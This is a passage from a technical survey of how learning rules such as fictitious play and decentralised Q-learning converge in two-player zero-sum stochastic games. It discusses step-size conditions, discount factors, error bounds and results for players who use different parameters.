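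Both players need the same discount factor because otherwise, as Sayin and Cetiner note, the game may not be zero-sum even though the payments in each round sum to zero. Suppose the row player's factor is 0.9 and the column player's is 0.5. If the row player pays 1 now and receives 1.2 in the next round, she gains 0.08 and the column player gains 0.4. In the proof, the target for S would contain γ₁v¹ + γ₂v², which need not be zero even if v¹ and v² sum to zero.

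Two cancellations depend on the players using equal step sizes. If their values of α differed, b₁ᵀQ¹b₂ would not cancel in M′, just as it would not in a matrix game. If their values of β differed, the immediate payoffs would not cancel in the update of S. Both players see how often the game has visited each state, so they can keep their step sizes equal without communicating, as long as they use the same formula. Sayin and Cetiner relax the requirement of equal step sizes for small enough discount factors.

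The payoffs need not sum exactly to zero. Sayin and colleagues show that if the two players' immediate payoffs sum to at most d in absolute value, their estimates of Q end up within d(1 + γ)/(γ(1 − γ)²) of the equilibrium values. This bound is 12d at γ = 0.5 and about 56d at γ = 0.8.

### Players who do not know the game

Sayin and colleagues also give a version for players who don't know their payoffs or the probabilities of moving between states in advance, but can see the state and the opponent's actions. After each round, a player updates only her estimate for the pair of actions just played. She uses the payoff she received, and replaces the average over all possible next states with the value of the state that came next. Each player takes a random action with a small probability ε so that every pair keeps occurring.

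This adds noise, so the squares of both step sizes must have a finite sum. It also complicates coordinating the estimates with the beliefs, because the step size for a pair depends on how often that pair has occurred, which may be far less often than the players have visited the state. If a pair occurs in one visit out of 50, then after 10,000 visits its step size is the one for its 200th occurrence. The condition on the ratio must therefore allow for this lag. For any fraction m, β after mc occurrences divided by α after c visits must go to zero as c grows. The step sizes α = 1/c^0.51 and β = 1/c satisfy this.

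The random actions keep the players from reaching an exact equilibrium. Their estimates of Q end up within

εD(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)², where D = (max |r¹| + max |r²|)/(1 − γ),

of the equilibrium values, and r¹ and r² are the two players' immediate payoffs. In the two-state example D is 12, so the bound is 72ε, or 0.72 if the players explore in one round out of 100. The bound on how much a player could gain by deviating is 864ε. At ε = 0.01 this is 8.6, which is useless because no total payoff in the game is below −3 or above 2.7. To guarantee a gain of at most 0.1, the players would have to explore only about once in 8,640 rounds.

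These are worst-case bounds. Sayin and colleagues simulated a game with three states, four actions per player and a discount factor of 0.8, in which players acted randomly in 2% of rounds. The estimated values still settled near the equilibrium values, though more slowly and with more noise than when the players knew the game. Chen and colleagues study a rule for players who see only their own payoffs.

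### Versions with a shared continuation value

The proof is much easier if both players use the same estimate of each state's value. One player's future gain is then the other's loss, so every auxiliary game is zero-sum and M is the duality gap. The only remaining difficulty is that the payoffs drift.

*Fictitious play applied to sequences of games and discounted stochastic games* (Koos Vrieze and Stef Tijs, 1982) gives a way to compute equilibria without solving a linear program for every state at every step of value iteration. Both players best-respond in auxiliary games that share the same continuation values, and the procedure updates those values using only one player's payoff estimate. The zero-sum matrix games at each state then converge, and fictitious play approaches equilibrium in the limiting game. This works well when a single program plays both sides, but two opponents would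 have no reason to adopt one side's estimate.

Leslie, Perkins and Xu (2020), in *Best-response Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, treat the shared value as something that both players compute in the same way. Play takes place in continuous time. In every state at once, each player moves her mixed strategy towards a best response in the auxiliary game at a constant rate. The continuation value u(s) is the average payoff so far in the auxiliary game at s, so it changes at a rate proportional to 1/t:

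u′(s) = (current auxiliary payoff at s − u(s))/t.

The strategies keep up with this ever slower drift, so the gap in each auxiliary game goes to zero, and the values and strategies converge to those of the stochastic game. Without the separation of speeds, the known result is more limited. In 2013 Perkins studied players who work out the future payoff from the current strategies at every moment, and he proved convergence only for sufficiently impatient players.

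Leslie and colleagues also state that u(s) approaches the true value at rate 1/t, which cannot hold in general. They measure payoffs per round, so the auxiliary payoff is 1 − γ times the immediate payoff plus γ times the continuation value. Suppose the game is matching pennies, with one state and a true value of 0, and both players start at equilibrium and stay there. Then u′ = −(1 − γ)u/t, so the error shrinks like t^(−(1−γ)), which is 1/√t at γ = 1/2. This is the same slow rate as in the example with the constant error k.

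In this process the players know each other's mixed strategies and change their own in all states at once. Leslie and colleagues therefore add a version that is closer to actual play. The game stays in each state for a random length of time, during which each player best-responds in that state's auxiliary game to the play they expect from the other. The players revise these expectations only for the current state, but they keep updating the shared continuation values of all states. Leslie and colleagues justify this by noting that nobody observes these values. This process also converges if every state can follow every other, whichever actions the players choose.

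*Best-Response Dynamics and Fictitious Play in Identical-Interest and Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Baudin and Laraki, 2022) keeps the shared value but moves to play in rounds, including a version in which the players update only the current state. Its main convergence results are for games in which both players receive identical payoffs, where the strategies and values may even change on the same timescale. For zero-sum games, it gives a bound on the remaining error, as one would expect from the argument about the gap. If the payoffs drift at a fixed fraction of the speed of learning, the gap stops falling when the drift raises it as fast as learning reduces it, and a smaller fraction leaves a smaller gap.

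Sharing a value is a strong requirement in a zero-sum game because two opponents must always agree on how much each stands to win. Sayin and colleagues instead let each player keep a separate estimate and prove that the two estimates eventually agree, but both players must use the same step sizes and discount factor.

### Average payoffs and a counterexample

All of these proofs rely on discounting. If players instead care about their average payoff per round over an infinite future, γ is in effect 1. No λ can then lie between 1 and 1/γ, and the sum S of the two players' estimates need not shrink. Value iteration also no longer shrinks every error, because an overestimate of the same size in every state would remain after every step.

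Schoenmakers, Flesch and Thuijsman (2007), in *Fictitious play in stochastic games*, extended fictitious play from matrix games to stochastic games with average payoffs and constructed a very small example in which it does not converge. The game has two players, two states, two actions per player in each state, and a unique stationary equilibrium. Sayin and colleagues contrast this with ordinary games with two players and two actions each, where fictitious play always converges under a suitable tie-breaking rule, even if the game is not zero-sum. Schoenmakers and colleagues state their result for games in which each player has a separate payoff matrix, so it does not settle whether fictitious play converges in zero-sum stochastic games with average payoffs.

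For zero-sum games, Leslie and colleagues avoided this difficulty by letting the discount factor γ rise towards 1 more slowly than everything else in their process changes, so the strategies adapt to the current continuation values, and the continuation values adapt to the current discount factor. The payoff in each auxiliary game then converges to the asymptotic value, the limit of the value per round as γ goes to 1. In the two-state example, the value per round from state 1 is 0.5 at γ = 0.5, 0.28 at γ = 0.9 and 0.22 in the limit. The row player's value falls because the more she cares about the future, the more she loses from a visit to state 2, and the column player can exploit this by playing action 1 more often in state 1.

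## Q-learning in stochastic games without seeing the opponent

Fictitious play in a stochastic game requires each player to see the opponent's actions. So does minimax Q-learning, which Michael Littman introduced in 1994 and which converges in zero-sum games. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) notes that minimax Q-learning also requires players to know the structure of the game and solve a matrix game at every step. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a rule with none of these requirements. A player using it sees the current state and her own payoffs, and need not know that the game is zero-sum or even that she has an opponent.

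### Fast payoff estimates and slow values

The rule extends individual Q-learning to games with several states. For each state s, a player keeps an estimate qₛ(i) of what each of her own actions i earns there, including the expected future, and an estimate v(s) of what the state is worth to her. She also counts her visits to the state. A round in state s goes as follows:

- She computes the logit response x to her estimates qₛ and draws an action i from it.
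- She receives a payoff r and updates the value of the state: v(s) ← v(s) + β(x·qₛ − v(s)), where x·qₛ is what she expects x to earn.
- Once she sees the next state s′, she updates the estimate for the action she took: qₛ(i) ← qₛ(i) + min(1, α/xᵢ)(r + γv(s′) − qₛ(i)).

The step sizes α and β and the temperature τ depend on the number of visits to the state. Dividing α by xᵢ makes all the player's payoff estimates move at the same average speed, as in a matrix game.

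In the two-state game with γ = 1/2, a match on action 1 in state 1 gives the row player 2 but leads to the less favourable state 2. Suppose she is in state 1 and estimates 0.2 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, with a temperature of 0.1, α = 0.01 and β = 0.001. Her value estimates are 0.5 for state 1 and −1 for state 2. She plays action 1 with probability 0.881 and expects to earn 0.176, so her value estimate for state 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.4997. If both players choose action 1, she earns 2 and moves to state 2. Adding the discounted value of state 2 gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which raises her estimate for action 1 from 0.2 to 0.215.

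The values v have to move slowly because the player cannot see her opponent's actions. Under fictitious play she keeps a payoff estimate for every pair of actions and can update them all slowly. Here she has only qₛ, which also depends on how the opponent is currently playing, so she must update it fast enough to follow him and slow down v instead. If v hardly moves, the payoffs of the auxiliary stage games hardly move either, and the players are close to using individual Q-learning in a fixed matrix game.

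### Rational and convergent

Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed in 2001 that a learning rule should be both rational and convergent. A rule is rational if a player who uses it learns a best response whenever the opponent's strategy settles down. It is convergent if play reaches an equilibrium when both players use it. A rule can have one property without the other. Always playing an equilibrium computed in advance is convergent, but it never exploits a weak opponent. Fictitious play is rational, but two players who use it in Shapley's three-by-three game cycle forever.

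Sayin and colleagues proved both properties, in an approximate and an exact version. Both versions require that

- α and β lie between 0 and 1, never increase, go to zero and have infinite sums;
- for any fraction M, β after Mc visits divided by α after c visits falls below any given λ once c exceeds some polynomial in 1/λ;
- the change in temperature from one visit to the next, divided by α, goes to zero.

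The second condition is a stricter form of two-timescale learning, which allows for the same lag in the estimates as fictitious play in an unknown game. Step sizes of α = 1/cᵃ and β = 1/cᵇ with 1/2 < a < b ≤ 1 satisfy it. The remaining conditions differ between the versions. Here D is R/(1 − γ), the largest total payoff possible if no single payoff exceeds R in absolute value:

| | Approximate version | Exact version |
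|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Falls to a positive limit τ̄ | Falls to zero |
| Step size α | The squares have a finite sum | α^(2−ρ) has a finite sum for some ρ between 0 and 1, and α^ρ × exp(4D/τ) stays bounded |
| Reachability | Some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other | Every infinite sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other |

In both columns, "can lead" means "leads with positive probability within a fixed number of rounds". The exact version needs the stronger condition because, as the temperature goes to zero, some actions become so rare that the players could stop visiting states that only those actions reach. The two-state game meets only the weaker condition, since players who keep choosing action 2 in state 1 never reach state 2.

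In the exact version, both players' value estimates converge to the equilibrium values with probability one. In the approximate version, their long-run error is at most

τ̄ × ln(mn) × (2 + λ − λγ) / ((1 − λγ)(1 − γ)),

where m and n are the players' numbers of actions and λ is a number between 1 and 1/γ. For the two-state game, with λ close to 1, this is about 14 times the limiting temperature.

The guarantee for strategies applies to weighted averages over past visits, not to the strategies in use. In the exact version, these averages approach equilibrium. In the approximate version, the bound on what a player could gain by deviating from them is about 78 times the limiting temperature in the two-state game. To guarantee a gain of at most 0.1, the temperature must end up below 0.0013.

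The rationality theorem has the same two versions. If the opponent's strategy approaches a fixed strategy that gives every action a positive probability, the player's values approach the best she can achieve against it, and her average strategy approaches a best response.

The proof first treats each state separately, holding the values constant, and then combines the states. As in the fictitious play of Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar, each player values a state at nearly their best-response payoff, so the two players' values may sum to more than zero. The proof uses a similarly truncated Lyapunov function to show that, in the long run, the auxiliary games the players perceive become zero-sum and their payoff estimates match the payoffs against the opponent's average play.

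### How slowly the temperature may fall

The bound on α^ρ × exp(4D/τ) means the temperature can fall no faster than 1/ln c. If it fell faster, the effective steps α/xᵢ for rare actions could grow too large.

Sayin and colleagues simulate a game with five states, three actions per player in each state, a discount factor of 0.6 and payoffs of at most 1. For the exact version, they start the temperature at 0.07 and lower it by a formula that meets their condition. After a million visits to a state, it has fallen only to 0.066, and halving it would take about 3 × 10⁹⁸ visits.

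In 20 runs with α = 1/c^0.9 and β = 1/c, the value estimates settled at the equilibrium values, and the two players' estimates summed to nearly zero. The temperature stays almost constant over any feasible run, so the smoothing bias in this game must already have been small, and the experiment gives little evidence about what a vanishing temperature achieves. The two timescales are also barely separate, since β is still 40% of α after 10,000 visits.

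For the approximate version, they used a temperature that falls like 45,000/c after c visits, towards a limit of 0.0002. They say they chose the starting temperatures "to generate aesthetic plots". The temperature is still 45 after 1,000 visits, so the players mix almost evenly for a long time, whatever they have learned. The values ended up close to the equilibrium values, as the theorem predicts.

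The game is also less varied than it sounds. Sayin and colleagues draw random payoffs and scale those in state s by exp(s²) before normalising them. By this formula, payoffs in state 4 are typically about 8,000 times smaller than in state 5, and those in the other states are smaller still. The players therefore mostly learn how to play state 5 and how to move in and out of it. Sayin and colleagues also report convergence in a larger game.

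### Why different speeds would be a form of coordination

In some earlier convergence results for zero-sum games, one player learns much faster than the other. For example, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich analysed a policy-gradient method in 2020 in which the players use step sizes of different orders. The fast player can then treat the slow one as almost stationary, which removes much of the difficulty of two players learning at once.

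Sayin and colleagues consider it a merit that their rule does not require one player to learn faster than the other. They regard deciding who learns faster as implicit coordination. Two opponents would find it hard to agree on this because the faster role is more attractive. The fast player keeps exploiting the slow player's current strategy, so the slow player earns close to her worst case while she learns. Sayin and colleagues object similarly to rules that require the players to hold their strategies fixed during the same stretches of play.

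Even with a symmetric rule, the players must somehow have arrived at the same formulas for α, β and τ, because the convergence theorem assumes that both use the same sequences. But neither has to know which role is hers, and one published rule would serve both.

### Counting the rounds

The theorem of Sayin and colleagues gives no rate. Chen and colleagues proved the first bound on the number of rounds for a best-response rule in this setting. They start from their matrix-game rule, in which each player moves a stored strategy slowly towards the logit response, and run it in batches of K rounds:

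- During a batch, both players keep their values fixed. They move their strategies in every state by a fraction β, and update the payoff estimate for the state and action that just occurred by a fraction α, without dividing by its probability.
- At the end of the batch, each player sets v(s) to x·qₛ in every state, where x is her current strategy there. The next batch continues from the current state of the game.

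Each batch approximates one step of Shapley's value iteration. Both players must use the same K so that they update their values in the same round. This requirement is a mild form of the coordination that Sayin and colleagues wanted to avoid.

The error measure is the expected duality gap of the whole stochastic game, which is the sum of the discounted payoffs each player could gain by deviating alone from the strategies at the end of the last batch, when the first state comes from a given distribution. After T batches, the bound on this gap has a part that shrinks by a factor of (1 + γ)/2 per batch, apart from a factor of T. Since (1 + γ)/2 is 0.75 at γ = 0.5 and 0.995 at γ = 0.99, reducing this part a hundredfold takes roughly 16 batches at the lower γ and 920 at the higher, ignoring the factor of T. The errors from learning within a batch shrink like 1/√K, apart from logarithmic factors.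 The smoothing bias, a constant times τ ln m/(1 − γ)², does not shrink as T or K grows.

The players therefore need about 1/ε² rounds to bring the error within ε of that bias, compared with 1/ε in a matrix game.

### Four errors that depend on one another

Chen and colleagues' proof tracks four quantities:

- E, the error of the two players' values;
- Z, the largest absolute value of v¹(s) + v²(s) in any state, which is zero if the players agree on what the states are worth;
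- G, the largest smoothed duality gap in any state's auxiliary game;
- W, the squared error of the payoff estimates.

From one batch to the next, and on average from one round to the next within a batch, they satisfy

E_new ≤ γE + 4Z + 4G + 2√W + 6τ ln m
Z_new ≤ γZ + 2√W
G_new ≤ (1 − 3β/4)G + C(β² + βW + βZ²)
W_new ≤ (1 − κα)W + βG/4 + Cα²,

where C stands for constants, κ depends on how often the rarest state and action occur, and the last line omits a logarithmic factor. This is the form in the 2024 version by Chen and colleagues.

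The line for Z shows an advantage over fictitious play. A player who stores her own strategy can value a state at what that strategy currently earns, without assuming that she will switch to a best response. If the payoff estimates were exact, the immediate payoffs would cancel when the two players' values are added, leaving only γ times an average of v¹ + v². Disagreement between the players would then shrink, so only estimation errors sustain it.

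The inequalities are circular, because the bound on Z depends on W, the bound on W depends on G, and the bound on G depends on Z. Adding the last two lines and applying them repeatedly gives a bound of the form G + W ≤ (a small term) + CZ². Substituting this bound directly into the line for Z fails, because γ plus a constant may exceed 1.

Chen and colleagues therefore use the bound twice. They first substitute the bound on G into the line for W. G affects W only through β, while W shrinks at a rate proportional to α, so the Z² term in the bound on W now has the factor β/α. If this ratio is small enough, 2√W is at most (1 − γ)Z/2 plus a small term. Z then shrinks by a factor of γ + (1 − γ)/2 = (1 + γ)/2 per batch, which is the factor in the bound. The bound on Z then gives bounds on the other three quantities.

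The rate is slower because W shrinks like 1/K but adds an error of order √W to the values. A matrix game has no values to update, so this slowdown does not occur there.

The constants are a larger problem because discounted payoffs can add up to 1/(1 − γ), which widens the differences that the logit formula responds to. With two actions, a temperature of 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the guaranteed minimum probability of an action is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁹ in a matrix game. Getting within ε of an actual Nash equilibrium would therefore take a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε. In the 2024 version, the players mix in some uniformly random play, as in matrix games, and need on the order of ε⁻⁸ rounds.

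That version also makes a stronger assumption about the states. In 2023, Chen and colleagues assumed only that some pair of strategies makes the game visit every state without a fixed cycle. The two-state game satisfies this assumption because it holds when both players mix evenly. In 2024, they required the same of every pair of strategies that uses a fixed action in each state. The two-state game doesn't meet this requirement, because players who always choose action 2 never leave state 1.

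Both versions are also rational, meaning that the player learns an approximate best response to an opponent with a fixed strategy. This takes at most about 1/ε² rounds in the 2023 version, up to the bias, and 1/ε⁸ in the 2024 version. Chen and colleagues don't think the 2024 bound is tight, because against a fixed strategy the game is a one-player learning problem.

### Guarantees for the strategies in use

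Last-iterate results concern the strategies currently in use, not their averages. Chen and colleagues have such a result, but only for the end of the final batch, with K chosen in advance to suit the target error.

*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) combines the two approaches without batches. Each player updates her payoff estimates quickly, her stored strategy at a medium speed and her values slowly. The step sizes for the payoff estimates are divided by the action's probability. She moves her strategy towards an exact best response mixed with a small share ε of random play, whereas Chen and colleagues use the logit response. Donmez and colleagues treat the random play as part of the game, so that exploring players in the original game behave like players who make exact best responses in a game with slightly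 different payoffs and state transitions.

The rule converges to an approximate equilibrium, with error proportional to ε, in two-player zero-sum games and in games where any number of players receive identical payoffs. A player still needs only the state and her own payoffs. Donmez and colleagues do not say how fast the rule converges.

*The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) studies how fast two players' current strategies can approach equilibrium in a matrix game if neither sees the other's actions. As Zhang (2026) notes in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Fiegel and colleagues proved that the root-mean-square error cannot in general shrink faster than t^(−1/4), where t is the number of rounds, and a rule they published in 2026 reaches this rate apart from logarithmic factors. Zhang's own rule does the same in stochastic games,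 and with high probability its bound holds in all rounds at once and from every starting state. Under this bound, halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with 256 under Chen and colleagues' bound and more than 500 under the best earlier bound for all rounds, by Cai and colleagues in 2023.

Zhang divides play into covers, each of which ends once every state has occurred at least once. During a cover the values stay fixed. The player shifts her strategy towards actions with high payoffs and adds the bonus Σ ln xᵢ, which keeps every action's probability xᵢ away from zero. She also keeps a fast running average of her payoffs in each state. At the end of a cover, the values take a small, capped step towards these averages. The bonus's weight τ then falls, but more slowly if the values are far from the averages. Near the end of learning, each cover reduces τ by an amount proportional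 to τ⁵, so τ is of order n^(−1/4) after n covers. The duality gap is proportional to τ.

The players never see each other's actions, but they know more than the players in Sayin and colleagues' model. Each knows that the game is zero-sum, which side she is on and how many actions the opponent has, so she can work out his payoff from her own. Because both start from the same estimates and see the same states, they compute identical continuation values without exchanging messages, as long as both follow the same formulas. Every auxiliary game is then exactly zero-sum. The rule is still rational against any opponent whose strategy converges.

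Ma's rule for networks of players relies on known payoffs and visible strategies. In stochastic games with three or more players, it still needs only about 1/ε updates, but the players must also know all transition probabilities, and the game must end after a fixed number H of rounds. The number of updates grows with the square of the number of players and the cube of H. In ten random games with three players, five rounds, two states and two actions, the rule reached essentially the same accuracy as a method that solves each state's game separately, and the number of updates grew roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

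Ma restricts the result to a finite horizon because finding even approximate stationary equilibria in the discounted version of these networks is PPAD-hard. This means it is as hard as finding equilibria in general games, for which no efficient method is known.

| Rule | What a player must know or see | Rounds or updates for an error of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Sayin and colleagues | State, own payoffs, a bound on payoffs | No rate |
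| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | State, own payoffs, common batch length | About ε⁻², plus a fixed bias |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | The same | About ε⁻⁸ |
| Donmez and colleagues | State, own payoffs | No rate |
| Zhang | State, own payoffs, that the game is zero-sum, both numbers of actions | About ε⁻⁴ |
| Ma | The full game and all current strategies | About ε⁻¹ |

Zhang's rate also requires a finite limit on the expected time to get from any state to any other under every pair of stationary strategies, although the players need not know this limit. The two-state game has no such limit, for the same reason that it fails the 2024 condition of Chen and colleagues. When a player can keep a state out of reach, neither of the two bounds that are polynomial in 1/ε and free of a fixed bias applies to players who see only the state and their own payoffs.

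## Why the proofs assume equal rules and parameters, and what happens without them

The theorems for fictitious play and Q-learning assume that both players use the same step sizes, and the versions for stochastic games add a common discount factor. The proofs need some of these assumptions, while others only make the proofs shorter. The table lists what the players share:

| Shared by both players | What the proofs use it for | If the players differ |
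|---|---|---|
| Step size for beliefs or payoff estimates (α) | Cancelling the payoff b₁ᵀAb₂ | Matrix games still converge if the ratio of the step sizes has a positive limit; for stochastic games, the proofs need a small discount factor |
| Step size for values (β) | Cancelling the immediate payoffs in a stochastic game | Proofs exist for small discount factors |
| Discount factor | Keeping a stochastic game zero-sum | The theorems on mixed learners do not cover it |
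| Response rule and temperature | Nothing | Play converges, but the temperatures move the limit |
| Information | Nothing, since it changes only the noise | Play converges |

Equal discount factors are the hardest assumption to drop, because a game between players with different discount factors is no longer zero-sum. Suppose that no payment exceeds 1 and that the players' discount factors are 0.8 and 0.79. Even if they agree on the value of every state, the sum of their discounted future payoffs can be as far as 0.05 from zero. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar's error bound for payoffs that do not quite cancel is about 56 times the discrepancy at a discount factor of 0.8. If that bound applied here, it would allow an error of 2.8 in a game where no total payoff exceeds 5.

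### Unequal speeds in a matrix game

Suppose that the average strategies x and y follow the best-response dynamics at different speeds:

x′ = c₁(b₁ − x) and y′ = c₂(b₂ − y).

The row player's step size sets how fast her belief about y changes, so c₂ comes from her step size and c₁ from the column player's.

Now split the duality gap at the value v of the game. The row player's part is p = max Ay − v, and the column player's part is q = v − min Aᵀx. Neither is ever negative. Let u = b₁ᵀAb₂ − v be the amount by which the current pair of best responses pays the row player more than the value. The steps that gave V′ = −V for equal speeds now give

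p′ = b₁ᵀAy′ = c₂(u − p)
q′ = −x′ᵀAb₂ = −c₁(u + q).

Adding the two lines gives

(p + q)′ = (c₂ − c₁)u − c₂p − c₁q.

The term with u is zero when the speeds are equal. Otherwise it can be positive or negative. In the diagonal game with payoffs 2 and 1, u is 4/3 if both best responses are action 1, 1/3 if both are action 2, and −2/3 if they differ. Near equilibrium, p and q are tiny, so the gap rises whenever the term with u is positive.

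The proof survives if each player's part is divided by that player's own speed. Let W = p/c₂ + q/c₁. Then

W′ = (u − p) − (u + q) = −(p + q).

The two copies of u cancel again, so W falls until the gap is zero. If c is the smaller of the two speeds, p + q is at least cW, so W shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ᶜˢ.

The diagonal game shows the difference between the two measures. Suppose that the row player uses steps of 1/t and the column player steps of 1/(2t), so that c₂ = 1, c₁ = 1/2 and W = p + 2q. Both start with even frequencies at time 1. Solving the equations by hand gives these switching points:

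| Time t | Row player's share of action 1 | Column player's share of action 1 | Duality gap | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 1.5 | 0.592 | 0.333 | 0.258 | 0.517 |
| 4.7 | 0.333 | 0.106 | 0.228 | 0.228 |
| 6.3 | 0.288 | 0.333 | 0.091 | 0.182 |
| 7.2 | 0.333 | 0.416 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| 9.0 | 0.403 | 0.333 | 0.070 | 0.140 |
| 13.2 | 0.333 | 0.228 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

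Between times 6.3 and 7.2, both players' best response is action 1, and the gap nearly doubles. W falls throughout. Convergence is slower than with equal speeds, which would give a gap of 0.038 at time 13.2.

Sayin and Cetiner extend this to play in rounds. Fictitious play converges to equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game if both players' step sizes go to zero, each player's step sizes have an infinite sum, and their ratio approaches a positive limit. Equal step sizes are therefore convenient but not necessary in a matrix game.

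The limit condition is stricter than it looks. Steps of 1/t and 1/(5t) satisfy it, but steps of 1/t and 1/t^0.96 do not, because their ratio, t^(−0.04), goes to zero. The ratio falls so slowly that it is still 0.58 after a million rounds. Two players who choose their exponents independently would almost never meet the condition.

Sayin and Cetiner suggest that a longer analysis could replace the limit with conditions on how far the ratio may swing. The equation for p + q shows that bounds on the ratio alone cannot be enough. Suppose the player currently doing better than the value learns at speed 1 and the other at speed 1/2. When u is positive the row player is winning, so c₂ exceeds c₁, and when u is negative c₁ exceeds c₂. The extra term is then always |u|/2, which is at least 1/6 in the diagonal game. The gap rises whenever it is below 1/6, so continuous play that starts away from equilibrium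 never reaches it. Recording the speeds along such a run gives two fixed schedules whose ratio stays between 1/2 and 2, and play that follows them from the same starting point never converges.

If the losing player learns faster instead, the extra term is always negative, so the gap shrinks faster than it would without that term. Bowling and Veloso proposed this principle, which they called "win or learn fast", for a different family of rules, in which players follow the gradient of their payoffs.

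### Mixing the three rules

Arslantas and colleagues extend the result to players who use different rules. For example, one player may use fictitious play while the other uses its smoothed form or individual Q-learning. Each player has her own step sizes, her own probability of seeing the opponent's action in a given round, and her own temperature, which may be zero.

The mixture works because all these rules change a player's payoff estimates by the same amount on average, as smoothed fictitious play and individual Q-learning do. Missing information makes the updates noisier, but the noise averages out. The family excludes players who neither see the opponent's action nor smooth their own choices, because they would stop trying actions that look inferior.

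The smoothed version of W now replaces the smoothed gap in their Lyapunov function for individual Q-learning. If the step sizes meet the conditions above, and the squared step sizes of any player who smooths have a finite sum, the average strategies converge with probability one to the equilibrium for the two temperatures.

Suppose the row player in the diagonal game uses exact fictitious play, while the column player sees only his own payoffs and uses individual Q-learning at temperature 0.1. In the limit she must be indifferent between her actions, so he plays action 1 with probability 1/3. Let p now be the fraction of the time she plays action 1. He chooses probability 1/3 at his temperature only if 3p − 1 = 0.1 × ln 2, which gives p = 0.356. The gap is then 0.023, about half the gap when both players smooth at temperature 0.1.

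The step sizes affect the path but not the limit, and they determine which averages converge. The column player's belief weights the row player's past actions according to his step sizes, so it may differ from the frequencies with which she played them.

The theorem also allows payoffs that nearly sum to zero. If their sum is at most e in absolute value and the ratio of the smaller step size to the larger approaches d, the smoothed payoff at the average strategies ends up within (2 + 2/d)e of the smoothed value. This bound is 4e for equal step sizes and 6e if one player's steps are half as large as the other's. Unequal step sizes therefore increase the error that the bound allows for a given departure from zero-sum payoffs. In stochastic games, the players' own estimates cause such departures.

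### Why stochastic games are harder

In a stochastic game, the proof for players with the same rules and parameters relies on the updates shrinking S, the sum of the two players' payoff estimates. Ozdaglar and colleagues write the update of S with a single step size β for both players. Both this update and the bound on the valuations rely on equal step sizes.

If the players use different values of β, their immediate payoffs no longer cancel in the sum of their estimates. Suppose both estimates start at zero, the row player's β is 0.1, the column player's is 0.05, and the column player pays the row player 1. If we ignore future payoffs, the row player's estimate becomes 0.1 and the column player's becomes −0.05, so the estimates sum to 0.05 even though the payoffs sum to zero.

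Unequal values of α weaken the bound on the players' combined optimism. For fixed estimates, the Lyapunov function now bounds a weighted sum of the players' excess valuations (the amounts by which they overrate the auxiliary games they perceive), as W does in a matrix game. But the update of S contains the unweighted sum. If the slower player's α is d_α times the faster player's, the faster player's excess has weight d_α, so it can be as large as 1/d_α times the bound on the weighted sum.

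Sayin and Cetiner deal with both problems for players who know their own payoffs and the transition probabilities, see each other's actions and use exact best responses. Each player's valuation is never below the value of the game she perceives, so neither player underestimates the equilibrium payoffs in the long run, and only overestimates remain to be controlled. To do this, they track a weighted sum of the two players' estimation errors, with weights 1 and d_β, where d_β is the limiting ratio of the smaller β to the larger. The immediate payoffs cancel in this sum, and converting it back into S introduces a factor of 1/d_β.

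After both corrections, an update moves the weighted error towards at most

γλ / (d_α d_β)

times its current largest value, where λ is any number above 1. The errors shrink if this factor is below 1. The theorem therefore states that play converges to equilibrium if

γ < d_α × d_β,

if the players visit every state infinitely often, and if β/α goes to zero for each of them. With ratios of 0.9 and 0.8, the discount factor must be below 0.72. If γ is the probability that the game continues after each round, such games last fewer than 3.6 rounds on average. With equal step sizes the limit is 1, which is the theorem for equal players. One player may be slower in α and the other in β.

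The simulated game has three states, four actions per player and a discount factor of 0.8. The ratios are 0.9 and 0.95, whose product is 0.855. The value estimates converged to the equilibrium values, but the example lies inside the range that the theorem covers, so it doesn't show what happens outside that range.

### A mixture of rules in a stochastic game

Arslantas and colleagues prove a result for stochastic games in which the players may also differ in temperature, in what they know about the game and in whether they see each other's actions. The two players' values of β need not even be comparable. In exchange, the discount factor must be below d/2, where d is the limiting ratio of the smaller α to the larger. The long-run error of each player's value estimates is then at most

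(2d + 2γ − 3γd) / ((1 − γ)(d − 2γ)) × (τ₁ ln m + τ₂ ln n),

where m and n are the players' numbers of actions.

With d = 0.8, γ = 0.3, a temperature of 0.01 for both players and two actions each, the fraction is 1.48/0.14 ≈ 10.6 and the bracket is 0.0139, so the bound is about 0.15. The bound grows quickly as γ approaches 0.4. At γ = 0.39 it is 1.64, as large as the largest total payoff in a game with payments of at most 1. If both temperatures are zero, the bound is zero and the value estimates converge exactly.

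How easily the game must move between states depends on who smooths:

- If both players use exact best responses, the game must be able to move along a route from any state to any other whichever actions they choose.
- If only one player does, each move on the route must be possible for all of that player's actions, combined with at least one action of the other.
- If both smooth, each move needs only one suitable pair of actions.

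The two-state example, where the game leaves state 1 only after both players choose action 1, meets the condition only if both players smooth.

The factor of 1/2 comes from how the proof bounds the players' errors. Since the two values of β may be entirely different, no fixed weighting makes the immediate payoffs cancel. The proof instead bounds the sum of the errors by twice the larger one, so the discount factor must be small enough to offset the 2. Arslantas and colleagues note that equal values of β allow tighter bounds.

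There are good reasons to think the true limit is higher. Even at d = 1 the theorem requires γ < 1/2, although decentralised Q-learning converges at every discount factor below 1 if both players use the same parameters. The error bound in the corollary for a learner whose opponent plays a fixed strategy also has 1 − 2γ in its denominator. That learner has a one-player problem, and Sayin, Zhang and colleagues prove that the same kind of rule solves it at any discount factor below 1.

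Neither condition implies the other. For d_α = 0.9 and d_β = 0.8, the limit is 0.72 under Sayin and Cetiner's theorem and 0.45 under that of Arslantas and colleagues. If d_β is 0.3 instead, the limits are 0.27 and 0.45. Both conditions are sufficient for convergence, but neither paper shows that its condition is necessary or gives a game in which play fails to converge above the limit.

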